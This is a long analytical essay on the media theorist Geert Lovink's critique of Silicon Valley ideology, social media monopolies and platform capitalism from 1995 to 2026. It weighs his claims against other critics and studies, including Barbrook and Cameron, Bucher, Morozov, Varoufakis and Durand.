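# Geert Lovink's critique of platform capitalism and Silicon Valley ideology

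## Who Geert Lovink is, and the first dispute with Silicon Valley, 1995–2008

Geert Lovink, born in Amsterdam in 1959, is a Dutch media theorist and activist who has criticised the internet industry since the mid-1990s in books, essays and interviews. The industry he now writes against runs on platforms, which are centrally owned online services where users, advertisers and suppliers must meet on the owner's terms. Platform capitalism is an economy in which firms profit by owning the digital places where others communicate, trade and work. *Principles of Stacktivism* (Lovink, 2020) held that what matters now is who owns the internet's data centres and cables. This is a question of political economy, the study of who owns and finances production, who gains from it, and what power follows. Much of Lovink's early work instead concerns e-mail lists, artists and free radio, and money became central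 to it only around the stock-market crash of 2000.

Lovink studied political science at the University of Amsterdam. From 1983 to 1999 he belonged to Adilkno, the Foundation for the Advancement of Illegal Knowledge, a free association of media writers that wrote *Cracking the Movement*, a history of Amsterdam's squatters. He also made programmes for Radio Patapoe. Monoskop's *Geert Lovink*, an encyclopedia entry, lists him as a co-founder of the Digital City, a non-profit internet provider for the Amsterdam community, and of nettime, an international mailing list he started with Pit Schultz in spring 1995. After four years in Australia and a doctorate from Melbourne, he founded the Institute of Network Cultures, a research unit of the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, in June 2004.

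In a July 2026 interview, *Beyond the Platform*, Gökhan Çolak said the institute was leaving the university after 22 years to become an NGO. Lovink, who was retiring from his post, replied that he was no manager and should have hired a grant writer early on. He added that nobody in the Netherlands should expect a reward for criticism.

### The Californian ideology

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two London lecturers who had just set up the Hypermedia Research Centre at the University of Westminster, wrote the essay that started the dispute. In the introduction to their book *The Internet Revolution* (2015), Barbrook remembers Cameron thrusting a copy of the San Francisco magazine *Wired* into his hands. Cameron was fed up with English people who would never privatise the National Health Service but embraced every free-market idea about the net. They posted their reply on nettime, and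 *Mute* magazine printed it.

In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron (1995) gave that name to Silicon Valley's mix of hippie individualism, free-market economics and faith in technology. They found two rival visions of the future in it. In one, which the writer Howard Rheingold had inherited from the New Left of the 1960s, computer networks become an "electronic agora" where citizens speak uncensored and share information for free. In the other, which *Wired* took over from the Republican leader Newt Gingrich and his advisers the Tofflers, networks become a perfect market where everyone is a free trader. The two visions can coexist because of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own laws and society can only follow. Anyone who believes this has no reason to choose between them, or to argue about politics at all.

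Barbrook and Cameron traced this view to the working conditions of the "virtual class" of programmers, engineers and game developers. These workers earned well and set their own pace, but worked on fixed-term contracts with no guarantee of another. Their jobs combined market discipline with some of the hippies' freedom, and so did the ideology. It also gave them the flattering hope that new technology would solve America's social and racial problems without any sacrifice on their part. Later critics call this solutionism, the habit of treating social and political problems as technical ones that a product can fix. Lovink makes the same complaint in 2026, about technology as "a solution for everything", though in *Principles of Stacktivism* he thought overuse had made the label nearly meaningless.

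The historical part of the essay lists technology and industry that taxpayers funded. A British government grant supported the Difference Engine, a nineteenth-century calculating machine (*Mute* printed the sum as £517,470, the 2015 edition as £17,470). IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. Public money paid for California's irrigation, highways and universities, and then for the planes, missiles and electronics that its companies sold to the military. The essay says that Americans had state planning too, but "they prefer to call it the defence budget". When Japanese firms threatened the American microchip market, California's libertarian entrepreneurs joined a state-sponsored cartel without ideological qualms. The longer version, which Lovink's institute reissued in 2015, adds that the internet depended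 almost entirely on the federal government for its first twenty years, and that hobbyists invented the personal computer.

Barbrook and Cameron contrasted California with Minitel, the French online network. The nationalised telephone company launched it in 1981 and gave a free terminal to anyone willing to do without a paper directory. Once enough people were connected, commercial and community services could find customers on the network. Barbrook and Cameron concluded that Europe should build its networks as a mixed economy of state, business and amateurs, with public action to connect every citizen.

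Louis Rossetto, the editor of *Wired*, replied that Europe's state technology projects had nearly all been disasters and that high taxes had held the continent back. The essay's history doesn't quite answer him. It shows that Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs relied on public investment and forgot it, which undercuts the claim that government only gets in the way, but it doesn't show that more public direction would have produced a better network than the internet. Barbrook and Cameron themselves called Minitel's technology increasingly dated, and Barbrook admitted in 2015 that *Wired* had one convincing argument, which was that the net was being built on the West Coast.

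Even sympathetic readers objected to the essay's comparison with slavery. *Wired*'s writers dreamed of a "Jeffersonian democracy" online, and Barbrook and Cameron answered that Thomas Jefferson had owned slaves and that the new order would again rest on people shut out of it. The journalist Gary Kamiya accepted the essay's main points but found the link between high-tech libertarianism and racism ludicrous. Barbrook and Cameron's more concrete claim, that telephone companies were already passing over poor inner-city districts, does not depend on the comparison.

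### Criticism from the inside

Lovink's own project in these years was net criticism, which meant criticising the internet from inside its culture, as critics do for film or literature. He set it out most fully in *My First Recession* (2003, reprinted 2011), a book about what remained after the dotcom crash. Net criticism opposed both the sales talk of *Wired*, consultants and much of the technology press, and the intellectuals who looked down on the whole medium. Lovink's example of such an intellectual is the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who felt threatened "on all sides by interactivity" and praised his typewriter, which he did not consider a machine. Lovink thought such critics had no hands-on knowledge and could say nothing about how networks distribute power.

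Lovink therefore worked close-up. He read thousands of messages in the archives of mailing lists, several of which he had taken part in, and asked who owned a list, who moderated it and what happened when the members fell out. One of his cases, the Syndicate list for artists in Eastern and Western Europe, went through bitter arguments over the Kosovo war, became a target for trolls and fell apart in 2001 because its members could not agree on moderation. Barbrook and Cameron had covered two centuries of subsidy. Lovink's much narrower study adds a point they left out, that a network can fail to govern itself even when it has no shareholders and its members have excellent intentions.

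Lovink also criticized his own circle harshly. Nettime's writers had attacked the Californians' ideas, especially the stranger ones, such as the wish to leave the human body behind, but had paid little attention to business plans, investors and stock-market launches. Critics read *Wired* and hardly knew the business magazines *Red Herring* and *Fast Company*. By Lovink's account, there was almost no fundamental critique of dotcom business before 2000, the year it collapsed. In *Culture After Google*, a review essay in *New Left Review*, Bickerton (2015) places Lovink and the other nettime writers at "the dissident margins" of a debate that enthusiasts dominated.

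In 2003 Lovink mainly criticised journalists and publicists rather than the libertarian pioneers. He wrote that decentralisation, open standards, cryptography and anonymity "remain essential and worth defending". Two years later, in *The Principle of Notworking*, his public lecture at the Amsterdam school, Lovink (2005) still named "PR sales talk" as the main enemy. He did reject the libertarians' economics. According to the Institute of Network Cultures' page on *Dark Fiber*, his 2002 essay collection, the book calls for more political and economic competence in the community of freedom-loving internet users. He has since judged the pioneers more harshly, telling Çolak in 2026 that the pioneering decade itself was "already conservative-libertarian".

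### How the open internet was lost

Lovink also gives his clearest account of what went wrong in that interview. In his account, governments first privatised the public telephone networks, under the influence of Ronald Reagan and then under Bill Clinton and Tony Blair. Venture capital followed, with investors funding young firms in the hope that a few would grow enormously. Lovink finds venture capital's values in *Wired* from about 1996–97. Speculation produced the dotcoms, web companies whose shares collapsed in 2000, and left behind a great deal of unused optical cable, or "dark fibre", which he says "had to be used for something". Web 2.0, the next generation of blogs, sharing sites and social networks, grew out of what was left. Amazon dates from 1994, Google from 1998 and Facebook from 2004, but Lovink places the origin of Big Tech in this period of rebuilding. The companies could expand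 only once enough fibre, Wi-Fi and mobile phone masts were working, and smartphones then brought them everyone else.

The timing of the venture capital fits Lovink's account. Bickerton, citing the film-maker Astra Taylor, reports that American venture funds grew from $12 billion in 1996 to $106 billion in 2000. But this timing is weak evidence that the money closed the network, and Lovink himself says only that the decline "likely began" there. Newcomers may have found the commercial services easier to use, and Lovink offers no comparison that would separate the two explanations.

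Much of this chain is hindsight, and his books from the time describe parts of it differently. *My First Recession* presents the state-owned telephone companies as obstacles that had been slow to enter the internet business, and for a while dotcoms and non-profit activists were on the same side against them. Privatisation then disappointed both groups because it strengthened the former state monopolies instead of producing open competition. Nobody wanted to pay for fibre to every home, and Lovink thought the dotcom story would have gone differently if someone had.

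In 2003 Lovink complained of too little fibre, but in 2026 he explains Web 2.0 by a surplus of it. Both can be true if the surplus was in the long-distance lines and the shortage in the last stretch to the house. *My First Recession* does mention the hundreds of billions of dollars that went into competing fibre networks and the collapse of the telecom company Global Crossing, but Lovink never draws the distinction himself. He also uses the phrase "dark fiber" differently. Van Houten's review of *Dark Fiber* explains that the 2002 title used idle cable as an image for the unused potential of new media. In 2026 Lovink uses the phrase literally, for cable that went to the wrong people.

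In the early book, Lovink read the memoirs of failed dotcom founders and the gurus' apologies for the crash, and noticed how the gurus excused themselves. Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, who had written a handbook for the "new economy", looked back on three trillion dollars of losses and called the internet a miracle and a gift. John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, described the dotcoms as an assault by an "alien force" that the net had repelled, though he did admit mistakes of his own. Lovink read such stories as a way to separate an innocent California from a guilty Wall Street. They let the Californian ideology survive a disaster it had helped to cause. He argued instead that technology had been subordinate to finance since the mid-1990s, and that for some fifteen years a company's share price had mattered more than its profits or revenues.

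In 2003 Lovink listed blogs, free software and file sharing between users among the possible signs of a coming "Internet renaissance". He thought blogs might solve the problems of mailing lists, where one owner can rule as a benign dictator. *Zero Comments* (2007) covered blogs, wikis and social network sites and offered a general theory of blogging. In 2026 he blames the blog for the loss of the internet as a forum. Everyone on a mailing list writes to everyone else, whereas a blog has a host and followers who can only respond. Social media later reduced the response to a "like". This explanation based on design fits a little awkwardly with his explanation based on money and cable, since blogging needed neither venture capital nor monopoly to give one person the stage. Lovink does not say which cause mattered more.

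### Who pays for free culture

The defenders of the open internet answered the dotcoms by giving things away. Free software licences let anyone use, change and pass on the code, and Creative Commons licences let authors offer similar freedoms for texts, music and pictures. Barbrook went further than most in a 1999 essay, later reissued with *The Californian Ideology*. He described the net as a working gift economy that American capitalists were building without noticing, and called it, half in earnest, communism. Kelly, from the other side of politics, praised the same gifts. After the crash, he wrote that companies had made only thirty per cent of web pages and that people had made the rest out of love.

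Lovink valued free software and did not want copyright lawyers to seal off the net, but he objected to the gift economy's effect on the people who did the giving. The 2011 reprint of *My First Recession* carries a Creative Commons licence. The dominant gift economy went together with "rampant self-exploitation", he wrote, and working for nothing should be "a free option, not a default one". Artists and programmers had spent years making new software and content while venture capital vanished and state subsidies were only occasional. Lawrence Lessig, the American law professor, wanted to defend the original values of the internet in order to save capitalism from its own monopolies. Lovink asked him how an independent "digital commons" would fund itself if the market was no longer a believable partner in that defence. Lovink thought Lessig's position left the question open.

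Lovink states a second weakness plainly only in the 2026 interview, where he says that the Creative Commons movement was "too weak" to counter privatisation and venture capital. He does not explain why, but his earlier remarks suggest an argument, though he never states it in this form. A licence settles what one person may do with another's work, but it doesn't pay the author a wage or give authors as a group any bargaining power when a large company builds a business on what they have shared. Taylor's experience, as Bickerton reports it, supports this argument: digital giants offer free services as bait for an audience they can sell to advertisers, and struggling artists are expected to supply their work on the same terms.

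Free software did produce a kind of collective power, since volunteers and companies together built systems that no single owner can close. Barbrook still held in 2015 that open-source code and user-made content prove that people can organise large projects online without buying and selling. He is right that they can, but Lovink was asking who profits from the work.

An untitled Italian text on LibraryThing's *Geert Lovink* page, written in the vocabulary of the *Zero Comments* years, states his question bluntly: why should people give their content away while a handful of Web 2.0 entrepreneurs earn millions? The text calls for an end to the libertarian consensus and for sustainable ways to run a public infrastructure online, outside both corporations' short-term interests and governments' will to regulate.

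## Social media monopolies, surveillance and ideology, 2008–2019

In July 2011 Lovink and Korinna Patelis, of the Cyprus University of Technology, started Unlike Us, a research network of artists, scholars, activists and programmers on social media monopolies and their alternatives. Facebook then claimed 700 million users. *Unlike Us Reader* (Lovink and Rasch, 2013) collected the network's essays and reprinted its founding agenda, which the members had drafted together online. The members complained that three or four companies owned the Western social media landscape, and that researchers had focused on teenagers, privacy and identity theft while neglecting the political economy of these companies. They also wanted to know why users joined closed corporate systems so willingly.

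Lovink called critique and alternatives "intrinsically related". According to the agenda, the best way to criticise the monopolies is to support free software that people can install locally. Programmers presented ten such projects at the network's Amsterdam conference in March 2012. Spanish activists were using one of them, Lorea, which asked members who they wanted to share each picture or update with. Other sites offered fixed groups, such as friends or friends of friends. Lorea's drawback was that members had to keep making decisions. Solon Barocas, a data-mining researcher who contributed to the reader, thought such projects worthwhile even when they failed in the market, because they show that the dominant design is not the natural order of things.

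Friendster, MySpace and the Dutch site Hyves had all faded, and Lovink wrote hopefully that the fall of Facebook, Twitter and even Google was "only a masterpiece of software away". In the same book, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave reasons to doubt this. By his account, MySpace's members did not leave for a better service. People new to social networking chose Facebook, and MySpace's members switched only once Facebook was about as popular. Facebook could grow this way because no earlier network had reached anywhere near half of American internet users, but Facebook itself had since become too large for a rival to grow the same way. Narayanan welcomed the alternatives as a hedge against the companies, but he thought the likeliest future was "digital feudalism", in which a few brands sell closed systems of hardware, software and content.

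Nazione Indiana's *96 words on the future of the internet* (2012) reprints a short statement in which Lovink turned the network's aim into a demand. He proposed to stop following Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook and to return to "the original architecture of Internet as public infrastructure with decentralized nodes". He granted that this might be romantic and that the internet had a military origin, but he called the demand politically necessary and thought net criticism "toothless" without a utopia. Public control and decentralisation do not always go together, since a state can run a centralised network and private owners can run a decentralised one. In the reader, Lovink asked for an infrastructure that could defend itself against both "corporate domination and state control". He did not say who would pay for it, though the agenda listed funding among the difficulties facing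 alternative projects.

### The profile

The companies offered free services with simple interfaces and made their money from data about their users. In *What Is the Social in Social Media?*, Lovink (2012) compared this to a permanent opinion poll in which nobody has to answer questions, because software records every click, keystroke and keyword. What people say makes no difference to the business, since praise and complaints are equally good data. Lovink expected people to get bored with each platform and drop it, as they had dropped earlier web services, without any need for a revolt.

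In *On the Social Media Ideology*, Lovink (2016) admitted that "the herds have not moved on to greener pastures" and that alternatives to the dominant platforms had made hardly any progress in five years. To explain this, he went back to the French Marxist Louis Althusser, who held that ideology works through interpellation, in which an institution addresses someone as a particular kind of subject and the person becomes that subject by answering.

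In the kind of sign-up Lovink has in mind, a woman who wants to see a friend's photographs might first have to fill in a form. She picks a username and password, enters her birthday and school, and adds a picture. A few minutes later the site shows a greeting with her name and a prompt to post what she is doing. Without agreeing to any doctrine, she has accepted the site's description of her as a user with a profile, and she cannot act there as anything else. Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher who wrote for the *Unlike Us Reader*, compared Facebook's entry procedure to making a statement at a police station. The new member lists her own friendships and interests, much as an ethnographer would, and advertisers use the list to find her.

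Lovink holds that targeted advertising "cannot operate without" the profile. This is true only if the profile includes more than what people type into the form. *The algorithmic imaginary* (Bucher, 2016) describes a New York student, Kayla, who wrote on Facebook that she was single and broke, then looked at nursery decorations online for a baby shower present. Facebook showed her dating sites and pregnancy apps side by side. Kayla knew the company was tracking her, and she found the result bizarre.

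Her reaction fits the next step of Lovink's argument. He borrows the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek's formula that people know what they are doing and do it anyway. Users know about the manipulated news feed and the personalised advertisements but keep scrolling. The media theorist Wendy Chun, whom Lovink also quotes, places the illusion "at the level of doing" rather than of knowledge. Computer users know that the folders on their screens are not real folders but still treat them as if they were.

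On this account, it is unsurprising that Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by American intelligence changed so little. Lovink writes that they came long after people's daily routines had become fixed. Exposure works on people who act on a false belief and will give it up when corrected. If users already know that somebody is watching, and their habit does not depend on what they believe, more information will not change the habit. Lovink does not spell out this last step, but it follows from what he takes from Žižek and Chun.

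He offers no evidence that users did know. Bucher summarises two studies from 2015 that had differing results. Eslami and colleagues found that 62.5 per cent of their 40 Facebook users were unaware that software selected the posts in their feed, and some of them had blamed friends and family for posts that were missing. Rader and Gray surveyed 464 people, 75 per cent of whom did not think they saw everything their friends posted. Neither result is about state surveillance, but together they make Lovink's "we're all aware" look overconfident. Better information might have made a difference to the people who blamed their friends.

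Another, simpler reason to stay is that, as Lovink himself writes, everyone who counts is on the platforms, and social media have become infrastructure, as the post and the telephone once did. Someone who dislikes the tracking but stays to keep in touch with her relatives is making a reasonable choice, and calling that ideology seems unnecessary. Lovink doesn't separate this case from the pull of habit, although the two call for different remedies. She needs a way to take her contacts with her, while someone who scrolls out of habit might stay even with that option.

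### Beyond ownership

Lovink changes the direction of his criticism in the 2016 essay. He considers the "easy opposition of California utopians vs. Euro pessimists" out of date because larger questions, such as the future of work, have overtaken it. He writes that Barbrook and Cameron's essay on the Californian ideology had helped to trace the motives behind the internet, but that a history of motives is not much use if it cannot explain why social media continue to succeed. Enthusiasm was also no longer confined to California. Italian activists and artists knew every controversy about Silicon Valley but remained mostly positive about social networking.

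Lovink also remarked that political economy "will not be sufficient" for workable strategies, although in 2011 he had complained that a rigorous political economy of the monopolies was missing. His view had begun to shift by October 2012, when he set Unlike Us apart from the Marxist economics of Christian Fuchs and wrote that the monopolies' power was becoming too obvious to present as a research result. He seems to have reasoned that ownership and profit explain why a company wants people to return every hour, but not why they do. An alternative that differs from Facebook only in its owner may then attract nobody. Lovink therefore wanted to know which desires the constant updating serves. He avoided the word "addiction" because a term that applies to entire societies no longer distinguishes anything.

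Lovink kept economics in his critique. In the same essay he calls the platforms "the privately owned utilities of our century" and wants the next critique of political economy to include the internet fully. Economics may explain more of the alternatives' failure than he allows. The 2011 agenda had included the question of whether capital mattered more than software in getting people to adopt a platform, and Narayanan explains Facebook's growth without a theory of desire. Lovink makes a fair case that ownership does not explain everything about users, but he does not show that what it leaves unexplained held the alternatives back.

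### Sadness and design

Lovink took up the question of desire in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Sad by design the essay* (2019), and a few months later in a book, *Sad by Design* (2019). He focuses on small features of particular apps. Snapchat puts a flame next to a friend's name when the two have sent each other pictures every day. Teenagers treat a long streak as proof of friendship, and a few days offline can end one that took months to build. On WhatsApp, two grey ticks mean that a message has arrived, and they turn blue when the other person has read it, so senders know when someone has read their message and ignored it. YouTube's ranking favours frequent uploads, so video makers who take a day off drop in the ranking. Lovink cites press reports of burn-out among YouTube's top creators and speaks of "pre-programmed mental breakdowns".

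The sadness Lovink means is brief and mild. It comes at the end of a session on social media, when people have compared themselves with others and feel overlooked. He distinguishes it from melancholy and from depression and burn-out, which are more serious. In *Sad by Design*, a November 2019 interview from the Institute of Network Cultures, he said that people no longer go through their moods alone, because virtual others are always there and nobody can put the phone away.

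Lovink calls the evidence that sadness is designed "overwhelming". Most of it comes from journalism, other critics and users' own complaints online. It shows that these features distress some people, but not how many, and it does not support his claim that sadness is the "default mental state of the online billions". The word "designed" is also ambiguous. Snapchat plainly built the streak to bring people back every day, but that does not mean it wanted them to feel bad. Lovink's argument requires only that the company intended daily use. Daily use produces the data and attention that Snapchat sells, so the company has little reason to remove a feature that brings users back merely because some of them suffer from it. Lovink leaves this link to the business model mostly implicit. Paraphrasing the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he goes further and calls finding "personalized ways to make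 you feel bad" a goal of the system, yet a page later he warns against blaming Silicon Valley for one's misery.

The publisher's summary of the book presents boredom as the first stage of overcoming "platform nihilism", after which people can organise against the data industry. Lovink is less hopeful about sadness. The Los Angeles artist Audrey Wollen had described girls' sadness as a form of political resistance. Lovink replied that software had already turned the feeling into code, which removed much of its force.

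### The charge of invented passivity

Ekaterina Kolpinets, an independent researcher in Moscow, thinks Lovink invented these helpless users. Her Russian-language review article *Where's the Vibe?* (Kolpinets, 2025) deals mainly with his 2021 book *Stuck on the Platform* but treats the fault as typical of him. She writes that his users are an abstract mass with the same habits whatever their age, class or country, and that only geeks and artists seem able to lead them out. She compares him to the schoolmaster in the philosopher Jacques Rancière's work who constructs the pupil's ignorance so that he has something to teach. She cites the experience of Russian users who moved to Telegram, as well as a series of studies that she thinks he ignored. Ben Light, for instance, described how people choose which sites to use and when to mute them, and Sophie Bishop interviewed YouTube creators who trade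 theories about the recommendation algorithm.

Bucher's study is one of the best known of these. Between October 2014 and June 2015 she searched Twitter for remarks about Facebook's algorithm and contacted 47 of the people who made them. Twenty-five agreed to answer three or four questions by e-mail. Most had experimented with the system. Kate, who ran a page for parents in her neighbourhood, posted several pictures instead of one because she believed it gave her a larger audience. Nora, a Canadian student, posted late on weekday evenings but never on Fridays. Lucas commented on friends' posts so that more people would see them, and Jessa liked contradictory things to confuse the software. Richard left Facebook after its "year in review" feature showed a bereaved father a picture of his dead daughter.

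The people Bucher interviewed were certainly not passive, but she found them because they had already complained or wondered about the algorithm in public. Her interviews therefore cannot show how common such behaviour is. Many of their tactics also involved giving Facebook what they thought it wanted. Bucher argues that users also change the algorithm, because it learns from their clicks. This is plausible for a system built on machine learning, but she did not measure the effect.

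Kolpinets's other main source is Bonini and Treré's *Algorithms of Resistance* (2024). Lovink could not have considered the book in 2021, but it bears on whether he was right. Working with local researchers, Bonini and Treré studied food couriers in India, China, Mexico, Italy and Spain through interviews and long observation of the couriers' private chat groups. They also spent eight months with Instagram groups whose members tried to raise one another's visibility. For their work on political activism, they drew on 56 earlier interviews and seven new ones.

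Bonini and Treré's first example is Stefano, a photographer in Livorno who began delivering for Deliveroo during the first Covid lockdown. He earned almost 300 euros in his first week. Later he forgot to cancel a Saturday shift, his reliability score fell from 100 to 98 per cent, and the app began to offer him hours with few orders. Other couriers explained the drop in a WhatsApp group, and one taught him how to cancel without losing points. He said he would have quit without the group. The couriers got better at such tricks over time, but they also told the researchers that they earned less and felt more dependent on the app. Bonini and Treré themselves distinguish being active from having power, and note that the platform's software and terms of service limit what people can do.

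Lovink's own texts allow a similar reply, since they do not describe users as inert. In 2012 he wrote that the user "is no longer in a 'state of stupor'", since social media had got the silent masses talking. A note to the 2016 essay mentions growing evidence that ordinary people had stopped sharing personal material, and the 2019 essay explains how to read a WhatsApp message in airplane mode so that the ticks stay grey. He did tell Meyer, in *Q & A with Geert Lovink*, that there is "very little ordinary people can do" against the logic of Silicon Valley, but one reason he gave was that this logic actively involves all its customers. When Lucas comments on a friend's post, he may outwit the ranking, but he also gives Facebook another comment to record. When Lovink claimed in 2016 that platforms leave "zero space", he meant space for users to reprogram the places where they communicate, which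 none of Bucher's or Bonini and Treré's subjects could do.

Kolpinets is right, however, that Lovink generalises about billions of people from very little evidence. The couriers are also evidence against what Lovink told Meyer, that social media do not give groups the tools to organise, because they exploit only weak ties. Lovink preferred organised networks, the term he and the media theorist Ned Rossiter use for small groups with strong ties and a shared task. The couriers' chat in Livorno looks very much like one, and it ran on WhatsApp, which belongs to Facebook's owner and from which Lovink drew one of his main examples of sadness by design.

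The tricks did not change who owned Deliveroo or WhatsApp, but some couriers also organized. Kolpinets reports from the same book that members of a WhatsApp group in Naples set up a house where riders can meet and rest, and that informal groups elsewhere grew into official associations. Bonini and Treré also thank a Turin lawyer, Giulia Druetta, whose lawsuits against food delivery platforms helped defend the workers' rights. Such lawsuits can improve couriers' working conditions even if the company keeps the same owners.

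## How platforms gain power: venture capital, rent, data and AI, 2019–2026

Food couriers can organise against delivery companies, but those companies already control the orders. Lovink has changed his explanation of how companies gain such control. His 2017 essay *Medien*, written in German, argued that the logic of networks had itself led to centralisation. He thought his generation of researchers should have to explain why nobody had sabotaged it. By 2024 he had also included venture capital in his explanation. In a review for the Institute of Network Cultures, he described start-ups that use this funding and the logic of "scale-free" networks to grow very fast, and that can reach a monopoly "within months".

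Lovink told Çolak in 2026 that once a company has enough users, it no longer has to deal with competitors. It invites other firms onto its platform as suppliers and advertisers. A rival without venture capital, he said, stays small however good its product is. Amazon, for example, gets more sales and more data by letting outside firms sell on its site, as the French economist Cédric Durand notes in *Scouting capital's frontiers* (2022).

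### What network growth can do

Lovink doesn't explain "scale-free". In network science, it describes a network in which most members have few links and a handful have very many, with the share of members that have k links proportional to k^−α. The physicists Barabási and Albert explained this pattern in 1999 by preferential attachment, as Holme recalls in *Rare and everywhere* (2019). Each newcomer links to an existing member with a probability proportional to the number of links that member already has. Lovink presumably has preferential attachment in mind, since it helps whoever is already big.

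A hypothetical example, not Lovink's, shows how much being larger helps a service. Suppose a large service has 90 links and a small one has 10. If newcomers choose in proportion to links, the next one has a 90 per cent chance of joining the large service. The large service's expected share is then 0.9 × 91/101 + 0.1 × 90/101, which is still 90 per cent. The same holds for every later newcomer, so the large service grows but its share, on average, stays the same. If newcomers instead choose in proportion to the square of the links, the large service's chance of getting the next one is 8,100/8,200, or about 99 per cent. After a hundred more arrivals, it has roughly 95 per cent of all links.

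Luck can still produce a monopoly under the proportional rule. If both services start with one link, every final split is equally likely, so one of them ends up with 99 per cent or more in about one case in fifty, which is too rare to explain a whole industry. Under the squared rule, monopoly is the normal result. Krapivsky and Redner show in *Organization of Growing Random Networks* that whenever a member's pull grows faster than its number of links, one member ends up connected to almost all the others.

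For Lovink's mechanism to work, therefore, something must make the leader more attractive than proportional growth would. One candidate is Durand's point that a search engine improves as more people use it, so the dominant one is also the best. Another is money, which lets a company offer low prices and free services until rivals give up.

Scale-free networks are also less common than Lovink's phrase implies. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only 4 per cent met their strictest definition and 49 per cent met none of their definitions, while social networks were at best weakly scale-free. According to Holme, some network scientists reject such tests because they define "scale-free" by what a network would become if it grew forever. The results can also depend on the fitting rule. Wang (2026),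 in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, compared two rules on data from the same collection, and they gave different results for the variance of the links in about a tenth of cases.

This dispute matters less for Lovink than it seems to, because it is about links within one network, not the shares of rival services that determine whether one has a monopoly. *Digital Ecology* (Kleineberg and Boguñá, 2014) models how services compete for users' limited attention. In the model, one service can dominate, but the most probable outcome is that a moderate number coexist.

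### Months or years

Lovink names no company that became a monopoly within months. According to Durand, MySpace was the most visited American website two years after Facebook's founding. Uber had only recently made a profit when Durand wrote in 2022. In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, a 2022 essay in New Left Review, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov reports that Spotify lost $810 million in 2020 and had lost money since it began in 2006. Such long losses count against Lovink's timing but support what he says about capital, because few firms could lose money for over a decade without investors willing to cover the losses.

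Lovink's account of how platforms gain power leaves out the purchase of rivals, which takes capital and can be explained without a theory of networks. He knew about such purchases, and in 2017 he called it a tragic story that WhatsApp and Instagram, which had started as independent alternatives to Facebook, had become part of Mark Zuckerberg's empire.

The US Federal Trade Commission challenged both purchases in court and lost in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*, Judge Boasberg rejected the commission's attempt to treat Facebook and Instagram as a separate market from TikTok and YouTube. He accepted that apps for keeping up with friends may once have been their own market. But in passages quoted in Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*, he wrote that feeds had since shifted from friends'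 posts to short videos recommended by AI. The ruling counts against Lovink's claim that a winner eliminates "any further possibility" of technical diversity. However, TikTok belongs to ByteDance and YouTube to Google's parent company, so the case offers little evidence that a small newcomer could compete. Unlike Meta, Google lost in court, where two federal judges found that it had illegally monopolised search and advertising markets.

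### Rent or profit

A platform that others depend on can charge them for access. Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, developed this idea in *Technofeudalism* (2023). Techno-feudalism is the thesis that platform owners now live more on rent and control of access, as feudal lords did, than on profit from markets. In Varoufakis's version, users are "cloud serfs" whose unpaid posts and reviews add to the owners' "cloud capital", and ordinary capitalists are vassals who pay "cloud rent" to reach their customers.

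Lovink reviewed this book for the Institute of Network Cultures in 2024 and agreed with a good deal of it. Labour, markets and profit still matter, he wrote, but they no longer drive the system's development. He gave the example of designers, who used to buy Adobe's Creative Suite once and work offline for as long as they liked, but now subscribe to Creative Cloud. He did not agree that capitalism was dead, only that it was "lame and weak".

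Lovink objected to the word "cloud", which he considers a deliberately vague term from the mid-1990s that makes data seem to be nowhere. The data are on machines in buildings connected by undersea cables. He would rather study the companies behind the chips: ASML in the Netherlands, Nvidia in the United States and TSMC in Taiwan. He also complained that Varoufakis hardly mentions the change from networks to platforms, and asked why Marxists were looking back to the fourteenth century when they could be imagining a future for the commons.

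The point about buildings corrects the vocabulary but doesn't refute the argument about rent, since a medieval lord's land was material too. The chips are a bigger problem for Varoufakis, because Nvidia designs a product and sells it at a profit, as capitalist firms have always done.

Morozov had argued in 2022 that the platforms were capitalist in this sense. A pure rentier is like the owner of a waterfall, who collects money from whoever needs the water without doing any work. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.6 billion on research and development in 2017 and $27.5 billion in 2020. Google produces search results, which it gives away so that it can sell advertisers access to the people who use them. In Morozov's view, the theorists exaggerate the role of users' data in this business. Google's profits depend at least as much on not paying the publishers whose pages it indexes.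 Capitalists have always taken some of what they need without paying, through conquest and slavery among other means, so he sees no reason to call this feudal. He added that the feudal picture, with power divided among many lords, hides how much American military spending helped Silicon Valley.

Lovink answered that accusing people of "feudal glamour" was not enough, and that Morozov had never made clear the political danger of the vocabulary. This is unfair, because Morozov warns that it will lead critics to forget the state and make ordinary capitalism look better by comparison. Lovink even repeats the point about the state, then wonders why one shouldn't stay with "platform capitalism" after all.

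Lovink also quotes a definition of feudalism in Morozov's wording without giving its source. According to this definition, feudal lords took the surplus by political means, under the threat of violence, whereas capitalists take it by economic means. That makes Adobe a capitalist firm, because nobody threatens designers with violence if they cancel their subscriptions. Lovink himself writes that users do not experience what the digital oligarchs do to them as a violent attack, so his review supports Morozov more than he seems to notice.

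Lovink is more convincing when he uses a narrower idea from Nathan Schneider's book *Governable Spaces* (2024). Schneider uses "implicit feudalism" to describe online communities whose members cannot change the power structure unless someone has given them special permissions. The term fits the power of the mailing-list owners Lovink had studied twenty years earlier, and using it doesn't require a claim about the end of capitalism.

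Durand, whose book on techno-feudalism was Morozov's main target, gave a fuller economic reply. He conceded that the companies invest and innovate, but argued that they do so to gain control over knowledge and over the means by which others coordinate their business. Their earnings from that position are, in his view, closer to a road toll than to the price of a good. He also noted that fixed investment in the OECD countries had fallen as a share of GDP over half a century, and that profits at the 90th percentile of American firms had risen from 2.1 times the median in the 1970s to more than six times by 2017. He wrote that whether capitalism had already turned into something else was "a question of threshold".

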